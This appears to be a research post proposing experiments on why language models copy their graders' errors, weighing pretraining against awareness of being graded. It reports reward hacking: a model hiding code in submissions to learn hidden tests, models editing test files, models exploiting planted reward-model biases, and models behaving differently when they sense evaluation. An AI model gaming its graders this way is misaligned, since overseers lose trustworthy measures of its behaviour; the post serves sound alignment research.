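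The documents could also have inflated the gaps. A claim that an automatic grader prefers double quotes may be easier to believe than a claim that a company's leadership has made them a matter of principle. If this added 20 points to every measurement, the true gaps for gpt-oss-120b would be 13 and 66, but the increase would still be 53. This is why Højmark and colleagues put more weight on changes than on absolute values. But that approach assumes the bias stays the same. Training that made documents about graders more believable or easier to recall would increase both the bias and the gap.

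A starting gap above zero suggests that the later training strengthened an existing tendency. In the online discussion of Højmark and colleagues' results, one reader proposed that pretraining supplies the concepts of tests, evaluators and success criteria, and that reinforcement learning strengthens them whenever they help the model earn reward. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, which would favour tendencies that were already common when reinforcement learning began. The pretraining and awareness explanations could plausibly fit together in this way. But the data would look the same if the model had picked up the tendency in an earlier round of reinforcement learning rather than in pretraining.

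Kimi's starting gap of 2 points is slight evidence against a strong prior toward siding with graders. Kimi also learned from a great deal of human text, so its gap should have been larger if such text were enough to create that prior. But the documents were about OpenAI's grader, and Kimi has no particular reason to think that OpenAI grades it. Running the same experiment on a base model would measure the prior more directly.

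### Habit or pursuit

A model that always marks difficult tests as "skip" may have learned a trick that once earned reward, whereas a model that works out what the grader checks, and does that, can exploit graders it has not encountered before. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, saw something closer to the second behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol, which hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden set of tests. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models' misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like the pursuit of good results in training and evaluation.

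Results from the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b support the second description. The model had learned to edit test files, but the invented documents were about coding style and never mentioned that exploit. A habit of editing tests wouldn't by itself make a model switch from loops to comprehensions when it believes the grader prefers them. Højmark and colleagues infer that the model had learned a broad tendency to satisfy the grader.

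Even so, a large gap doesn't show what the model ultimately wants, or whether "wants" is the right word. The measure gives the same result for a model that values reward and one that uses reward to protect another aim. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motivations that fit training equally well. For instance, a model that wanted developers to keep its behaviour in the next version might act the same way during training. Redwood adds that the intended motivations can fit almost as well if the training prompts explicitly ask for the behaviour the grader will reward.

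There is a theoretical reason to expect pursuit to become dominant when training is varied. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking starts out rare but still becomes dominant if the training environments are varied enough, and the rarer it is at the start, the more variety it needs. To illustrate, suppose a trick works in only one environment, and the model tries it in 1 of every 100 attempts there. In every environment, the model also reasons about its grader in 1 of every 100,000 attempts. Reasoning about the grader is 1,000 times rarer, but every environment strengthens it, while only one strengthens the trick. If both earn the same reward and what the model learns carries over between environments, the reasoning grows faster once there are more than 1,000 environments. If it started out ten times rarer, it would need more than 10,000.

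A comment on *Physics of RL* adds that some motivations may improve faster than others. A model that reasons explicitly about reward may be bad at it at first, but the reasoning could help it explore and apply what it learns in one environment to the next.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments against data. The importance of variety could also help reconcile *SimHack*, where one trick was enough, with the results on o3. But a careful, honest approach to problems also works across environments, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over the behaviour developers want. Reward-seeking gains an advantage only where the graders make mistakes a model can predict.

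Højmark and colleagues describe a monitor that reads the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 and finds signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt doesn't mention grading and the model never writes about it. When Anthropic pushed Claude Fable 5's activations away from grader awareness, the model earned less reward in training. This suggests that the awareness helped the model earn reward, which counts against the view that it merely describes the effects of selection.

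However, suppressing grader awareness mainly reduced habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and caused no serious rise in misaligned behaviour, according to passages from Anthropic's report that a reader quoted in the discussion of Højmark and colleagues' work. Anthropic also made some training environments look more like ordinary use. This significantly changed some of the same coding habits but reduced grader awareness modestly at most, so those habits must partly depend on something other than grader awareness.

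## Which experiments would separate the two?

Experiments so far have changed either what a model had read or what it believed about its grader. Separating the pretraining explanation from the awareness explanation would require changing both independently while keeping the training labels the same. The full experiment is still a proposal, but several of its parts already exist.

### The crossed design

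The experiment needs four groups of models that differ in how much training they have had in predicting the labellers (a lot or a little) and in whether they have situational awareness of being graded. Each group has a different combination of the two. All four train on the same labels, some of which are wrong. The researchers then ask the models new questions that the labellers would get wrong, and measure the supervisor-error agreement, which is how often each model gives the labellers' wrong answer.

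The models must be able to answer these questions correctly. Otherwise, a model might repeat a mistake only because it can't produce the right answer. To check this, researchers can train a copy of each model on correct labels and keep only the questions that every copy gets right.

The labels should contain errors that people typically make and errors that no person would make. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. If the total is T and the difference is D, the right answer is (T − D)/2 and the human error is T − D. An equally simple but arbitrary error is 2(T − D), or 20 cents. One set of labels could contain the human error in puzzles about prices and the arbitrary error in puzzles about distances, and a second set could swap the topics.

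Two errors can be equally common without being equally easy to learn. *Accuracy Is Not Value* gives a mathematical example in which two groups of supervisors both have an average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other, depending only on whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest error. Researchers could therefore train a small network from scratch on each error and adjust the puzzles until it learns both at the same speed. Any difference in the large models would then be more likely to come from their pretraining.

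After thousands of wrong labels, every model will have learned both errors and the groups will look alike. In the earlier example with 20 wrong labels, each one favoured the simulator by about 4.25 bits. At that rate, if pretraining favours the human error over the arbitrary one by 30 bits, a model needs only about seven fewer wrong labels to learn the human error than the arbitrary one. The researchers should therefore test the models after 5, 10, 20 and 40 wrong labels, and not only at the end.

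The experiments should also test for mistakes that never appeared in the labels. For example, if 5 machines make 5 parts in 5 minutes, many people say that 100 machines need 100 minutes to make 100 parts. A model that has learned to answer like a hasty person should start making this mistake too. But a model can't pick up arbitrary errors that were absent from the labels unless it has read somewhere that the same grader makes them.

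The table shows what each explanation predicts, using invented rates of agreement. In each pair, the first number is for human errors and the second is for arbitrary errors.

| Practice at predicting the labellers | Knows somebody is grading it | Pretraining explanation | Awareness explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | No | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| A lot | No | 35%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| Little | Yes | 30%, 30% | 35%, 35% |
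| A lot | Yes | 35%, 30% | 35%, 35% |

If the pretraining explanation is right, practice at predicting people makes human errors easier to copy but doesn't help with arbitrary ones. If the awareness explanation is right, a model whose goal is to match its grader should copy both, as long as the labels contain enough information to learn them. If the model needs both the practice and a reason to use it, only the first number in the bottom row would rise. Awareness could also reduce copying, since a helpful model might recognize the wrong labels as its graders' mistakes and discount them.

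The experiment should be repeated with scores in place of labels. A label gives the model the answer to produce, so knowledge of the grader may add little. With scores, the model has to discover which answers the grader likes, and Cotra's argument implies that awareness should help most in this case.

### A model from 1930

The most thorough way to keep a model from learning about AI training is to give it only text from before AI training existed. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie-1930-13b, a 13-billion-parameter base model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a twin on web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation. The project's download page, talkie-lm, provides the twin for controlled comparisons. The proposed experiment would be to train both models on flawed labels and compare their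 errors.

Both models were trained extensively to predict what people write, but only the twin's training data describes language models and their graders. If the twin copied both kinds of error more often than talkie, this would support the awareness explanation. Equal copying would be harder to interpret, because awareness might make no difference or the twin might be no more aware than talkie. The twin is a base model, and base models almost never mention being tested. Talkie's training data also includes plenty of text about examiners, so talkie could infer that someone will mark its answer without any concept of AI.

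The two models also differ in other ways. The old text came from scans, and in a controlled test by Levine and colleagues, a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions reached 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of compute. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Talkie also lacks modern knowledge. It does worse than its twin on standard tests, and removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 closes only about half the gap. The two models are similar in basic language understanding and numeracy, which is a good reason to use arithmetic puzzles.

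Some later facts also got into the training text. Talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany, so researchers would have to check that it did not also learn about AI.

The chat version of talkie is a poor choice for this experiment, which requires a model that hasn't learned which answers a modern AI grader rates highly. Talkie may have learned this in training. Levine and colleagues took its first training examples from sources such as etiquette manuals and cookbooks, but they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers and finished with conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. After the judged stage, an earlier, smaller version answered in lists.

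Luo, Shinnick and colleagues reduce this problem in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on examples in which every answer uses only words from a passage written before 1914, plus a short list of function words. Modern models still wrote some of the questions and helped to select the examples. TypewriterLM is also weaker, scoring 43.3% on an easy science test, compared with 55.8% for talkie and 77.4% for Qwen3-4B, a small modern model. This makes it less useful here because it has less knowledge to leave out of its answers. The simplest solution is to use talkie's base version and present the puzzles and answers as plain text.

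The comparison would be much more convincing if researchers also gave talkie documents about AI training, written in the language of its own time. If the twin copies more errors because it knows about AI, these documents should make talkie behave more like the twin. They should have little effect if the difference comes from bad scans.

The labels could also include myths from different periods. The belief that sugar makes children hyperactive spread long after 1930, so it is a familiar human error for the twin but a nearly arbitrary one for talkie. If the pretraining explanation is right, talkie should be slower than its twin to copy new myths but about as quick to copy old ones. Poor data quality alone would not easily explain this pattern, since it should affect the copying of both old and new myths.

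### Web text without AI

Removing text about AI from a modern corpus avoids most of these differences. Tice and colleagues used a list of terms to flag 9.3% of their pretraining text, then replaced it with repeated samples of the rest. Their filtered and unfiltered models are therefore much more alike than talkie and its twin. A second proposed experiment is to train both models on the same flawed labels, which another team could do without repeating the pretraining because Tice and colleagues have released them.

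The filter removed too little information about testing for this experiment. It left basic knowledge about AI in place, and the researchers added about a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions late in pretraining to teach the models the evaluation format, so the filtered model has still seen a very large number of tests. The filter also removed stories about hostile machines, which changed the model's predictions about how an AI behaves as well as its knowledge. If the filtered model copied fewer errors, either change could be the reason.

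A more precise filter would remove only text about how developers train, grade and monitor models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests filtering such text, including information about tests that tempt a model to misbehave while someone watches. It expects its results on dangerous capabilities to carry over, though this remains a hypothesis. The comparison model should lose the same amount of text on an unrelated subject, such as cars, so that both models repeat the remaining training text equally often.

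Awareness that starts low might also rise during training, because the labels are evidence that training is under way. A long series of questions in one format, each with a short answer, looks much more like a marking exercise than like ordinary text. Arbitrary errors could make this worse, since a model might see an answer that no person would give and infer that the test is artificial. Researchers should measure awareness before and after training, separately for the two kinds of error. They could also hide the labels in ordinary documents, for instance as the solutions in a newspaper's puzzle column.

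### Documents about grading

Raising situational awareness takes less compute than lowering it because it requires no new pretraining. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) could teach a model that its developers score its answers to puzzles and use the scores to change it. The documents shouldn't specify which answers the graders prefer and, as in contrastive SDF, shouldn't describe an AI trying to please anyone.

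The effect of the documents has to be separated from the effect of extra training, so other copies of the model need placebo documents. Højmark and colleagues matched their opposing sets of documents in number, length, structure and tone, and a placebo should match in the same ways. Three sets would be better than two:

| Subject of the documents | What the model learns |
|---|---|
| How inspectors grade bridges | Nothing about AI |
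| How another company grades its models | How AI training works |
| How this model's developers grade its answers | How AI training works, and that this applies to the model itself |

If the second set raised agreement as much as the third, general knowledge would be enough, but if only the third set raised it, the model would need to apply that knowledge to itself. Researchers could complete the crossed design by giving all three sets to a model with a lot of practice at predicting the labellers and to one with little.

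Experimenters would also have to check that the documents worked, because a model can repeat a fact when asked about it and still not use it in a task. Højmark and colleagues found that their models rarely recalled the invented facts in some environments, even after they changed the usual procedure to make the facts more prominent.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* suggests a way to check whether a model believes it is being evaluated. Its documents describe a fictional company, Guild AI, whose models output a special marker whenever they believe this. Further training then favours answers that give the marker without any written reasoning about it. Researchers could teach models the marker and count how often it appears during the puzzles. They would have to use separate copies of each model for this, because the documents also teach the model that people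 evaluate it. Models might also output the marker in response to style alone, since the training contrasts benchmark questions with real conversations.

### The 52-error study

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the closest completed experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on about 520,000 invented documents about an Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 errors in reward models. One supposed error was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, first with example answers and then with reinforcement learning. They left the other five out of this training, including a preference for poems that end with extra rhyming lines about the poem itself.

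| Stage of training | Use of the 47 trained errors | Use of the 5 held-back errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After the example answers | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The starting rates are above zero because ordinary answers sometimes fit the errors by chance, as when a dessert recipe contains chocolate. Training on the documents alone changed the rates little. But after further training on 47 errors, the model also exploited the five it had never been rewarded for. A copy given the same later training without the documents reached only 20% on those five, so the information in the documents accounts for most of the rise. Two other ways of dividing the errors gave similar results.

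Marks and colleagues found that a few of the example answers had used the held-back errors by accident, so they ran a version with no example answers. The held-back errors still became more common. They also showed the model news articles that attributed a new preference either to reward models or to groups such as physicists and mathematicians. After training, the model followed the preference more often when the article attributed it to reward models. This is good evidence that the model had connected the 47 errors to their common source rather than learning them as 47 separate habits.

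However, the study can't separate the two explanations. The documents told the model both that reward models score its kind of system and what those reward models rate highly. The copy without documents was given neither fact, and there were no placebo documents. The student was also a finished chat model, so there was no comparison group with low awareness. Finally, the errors were all odd preferences that ordinary users don't share, so the study can't show whether human errors are easier to copy.

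The untested case is a model that knows the same 52 preferences but has no reason to connect them with its own grading. Researchers could rewrite the documents so that the preferences belong to the readers of a question-and-answer magazine, and leave the later training unchanged. If the model still used the five held-back preferences, a learned picture of an audience would be enough to produce the behavior. If it used them only with the original documents, the knowledge that these were an AI's graders would matter. A third copy of the model, trained on placebo documents, would show how much of the effect comes from the later training alone.

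This would be fairly easy to try. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the study with Llama 3.3 70B and released the model and its training data, including the original documents. Their model also learned to exploit the held-back errors when they trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, but not when they trained it only to imitate high-scoring answers. This is another reason to run the crossed design with scores or comparisons as well as labels. But Llama 3.3 was already a chat model, so the replication also lacks a group with low awareness.

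### Changing the practice at predicting the grader

The proposals so far mostly vary awareness. The design also needs students that differ in how well they can predict their supervisor. This is difficult with human graders, because every ordinary language model has been trained to predict what people write, but it is easier when the supervisor is a small model.

One proposed experiment uses two small models, A and B, that make different errors and each write a large amount of text. One student model trains on A's text and another on B's, with everything about the test topics removed. Some copies of each student then learn from A's labels, and others from B's. The pretraining explanation predicts that each student will more readily copy the errors of the model whose text it trained on. A general difference in quality between the two texts can't produce this pattern, because copies of each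 student learn from both sets of labels.

In the closest existing experiment, Goel and colleagues found that student models gained less from supervisors whose mistakes resembled their own. But they measured this similarity rather than assigning it, so the result may also reflect similarities in training data or ability. Randomly assigning the students different training text would remove this problem.

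Extra text can also teach the student the task, which makes the better answer easier to learn. In the weak-to-strong experiments, students first trained to predict ChatGPT conversations, without seeing any ratings, recovered 10 to 20 percentage points more of the gap when they later learned people's preferences from weak labels. So the text by A and B must leave out the test topics, and the experiment must count copied errors separately from overall accuracy.

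The same research includes an image experiment that uses AlexNet as the supervisor and involves no text. An image classifier can hardly know that it is in training, so this experiment fits well in the cell with little practice and no awareness. The smaller of its two students recovered about 58% of the gap, and the larger recovered 42%. These figures measure accuracy, not how often the students repeated AlexNet's mistakes. Researchers could fill the cell with more practice by first training some students to predict AlexNet's answers on a separate set of pictures. If those students then copied more of its errors on new kinds of pictures than the others did, awareness couldn't be the reason.

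### Base models and steering

Running contrastive SDF, which sets the grader's supposed wishes against someone else's, on a base model would show whether models tend to side with graders before post-training. No such result has been reported yet. The awareness explanation, in which later training on scores creates this tendency, predicts almost no such tendency in the base model and a stronger one after reinforcement learning. A strong tendency in the base model would mean that a model can learn to favour graders over users from text alone.

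A gap of zero would be less informative, because a base model continues documents and has no reason to treat a piece of code as its own answer to a graded task. The researchers would need to show that their method can detect the tendency in a base model, for example by training one copy to follow graders and measuring it the same way. They should also try prompts in which a document names its audience, since a base model might write for a reader described in the text without treating the text as its own work.

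Steering, which pushes a model's activations along a pattern while it works, changes awareness without any new documents. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* scored models from 0 to 3 on their remarks about being tested. Steering them away from the "real user" side and towards the "evaluator" side raised the score by 0.2 to 1.5 points. A version that measures how often steered models repeat a supervisor's errors is still only a proposal.

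If a trained model copies errors because it recognizes a grader, steering it towards the "real user" side should reduce the copying. If it answers as a person would whether or not it recognizes a grader, steering should make no difference to human errors. Steering during training would instead test whether the model needs situational awareness to learn the errors. A model might need that awareness to discover what the grader likes, then keep the behaviour as a habit.

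Pushing towards the "real user" side didn't consistently reduce remarks about tests, probably because there were so few to begin with, so it is hard to confirm that this push lowers awareness. Strong pushes damaged the models, and one began returning empty answers. The pattern also changes during post-training. In OLMo 3, the patterns from the later stages were almost identical to each other, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 (1 is identical), but the base model's pattern had a similarity of only 0.72 or 0.83 to them, depending on the model's size. Researchers would therefore need a separate pattern for the base model. They would also need pushes in random directions as a control.

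### How many questions and how many runs

The effects could be small, so the experiment needs many questions. To tell an agreement rate p₁ from a rate p₂ with an 80% chance of success and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of questions for each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

For rates of 30% and 35%, this gives 7.85 × 0.4375 / 0.0025, or about 1,370.

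It takes more questions to show that awareness has a bigger effect on models with a lot of practice than on models with little. This comparison, an interaction, combines the random error of four rates instead of two. Detecting an interaction of 5 percentage points takes about 2,700 questions in each of the four cells, or nearly 11,000 answers for each kind of error. Asking all the models the same questions could reduce these numbers somewhat.

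Only questions that the supervisor gets wrong count towards these totals. If the supervisor were wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, finding 2,700 errors would take 270,000 questions. TruthfulQA is also too small, with 817 questions. Puzzles with a known error solve both problems, because a program can generate as many as needed.

Many questions about the same error give less information than the same number of questions about different errors. Sheshadri and colleagues used 100 prompts for each of the five held-back errors. If answers about the same error have a correlation of just 0.05, the 500 prompts give about as much information as 84 independent ones (500 divided by 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95). This was enough to show a large effect, but an experiment designed to detect an effect of 5 percentage points should use hundreds of different errors, with a few questions on each.

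Results also vary slightly between training runs of the same model, and adding questions doesn't reduce that variation. In the check by Højmark and colleagues, final rates differed by up to 4 points across five runs, which suggests a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. At that level, detecting an interaction of 5 points would require roughly five training runs in each cell, even with 2,700 questions per run.

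Pretraining runs also vary, and repeating them takes far more computing. There is only one talkie of this size and one twin, so a difference between them could be partly due to chance, however often researchers repeat the later training. Each model by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a processor for training AI, so five filtered and five unfiltered models would take about 200,000 hours. Experiments with documents avoid most of this computing because researchers can give the different sets of documents to copies of a single pretrained model. Any quirks of its pretraining are then the same in every copy. The best experiment to run first is therefore probably the version of the 52-error study that replaces reward models with magazine readers.
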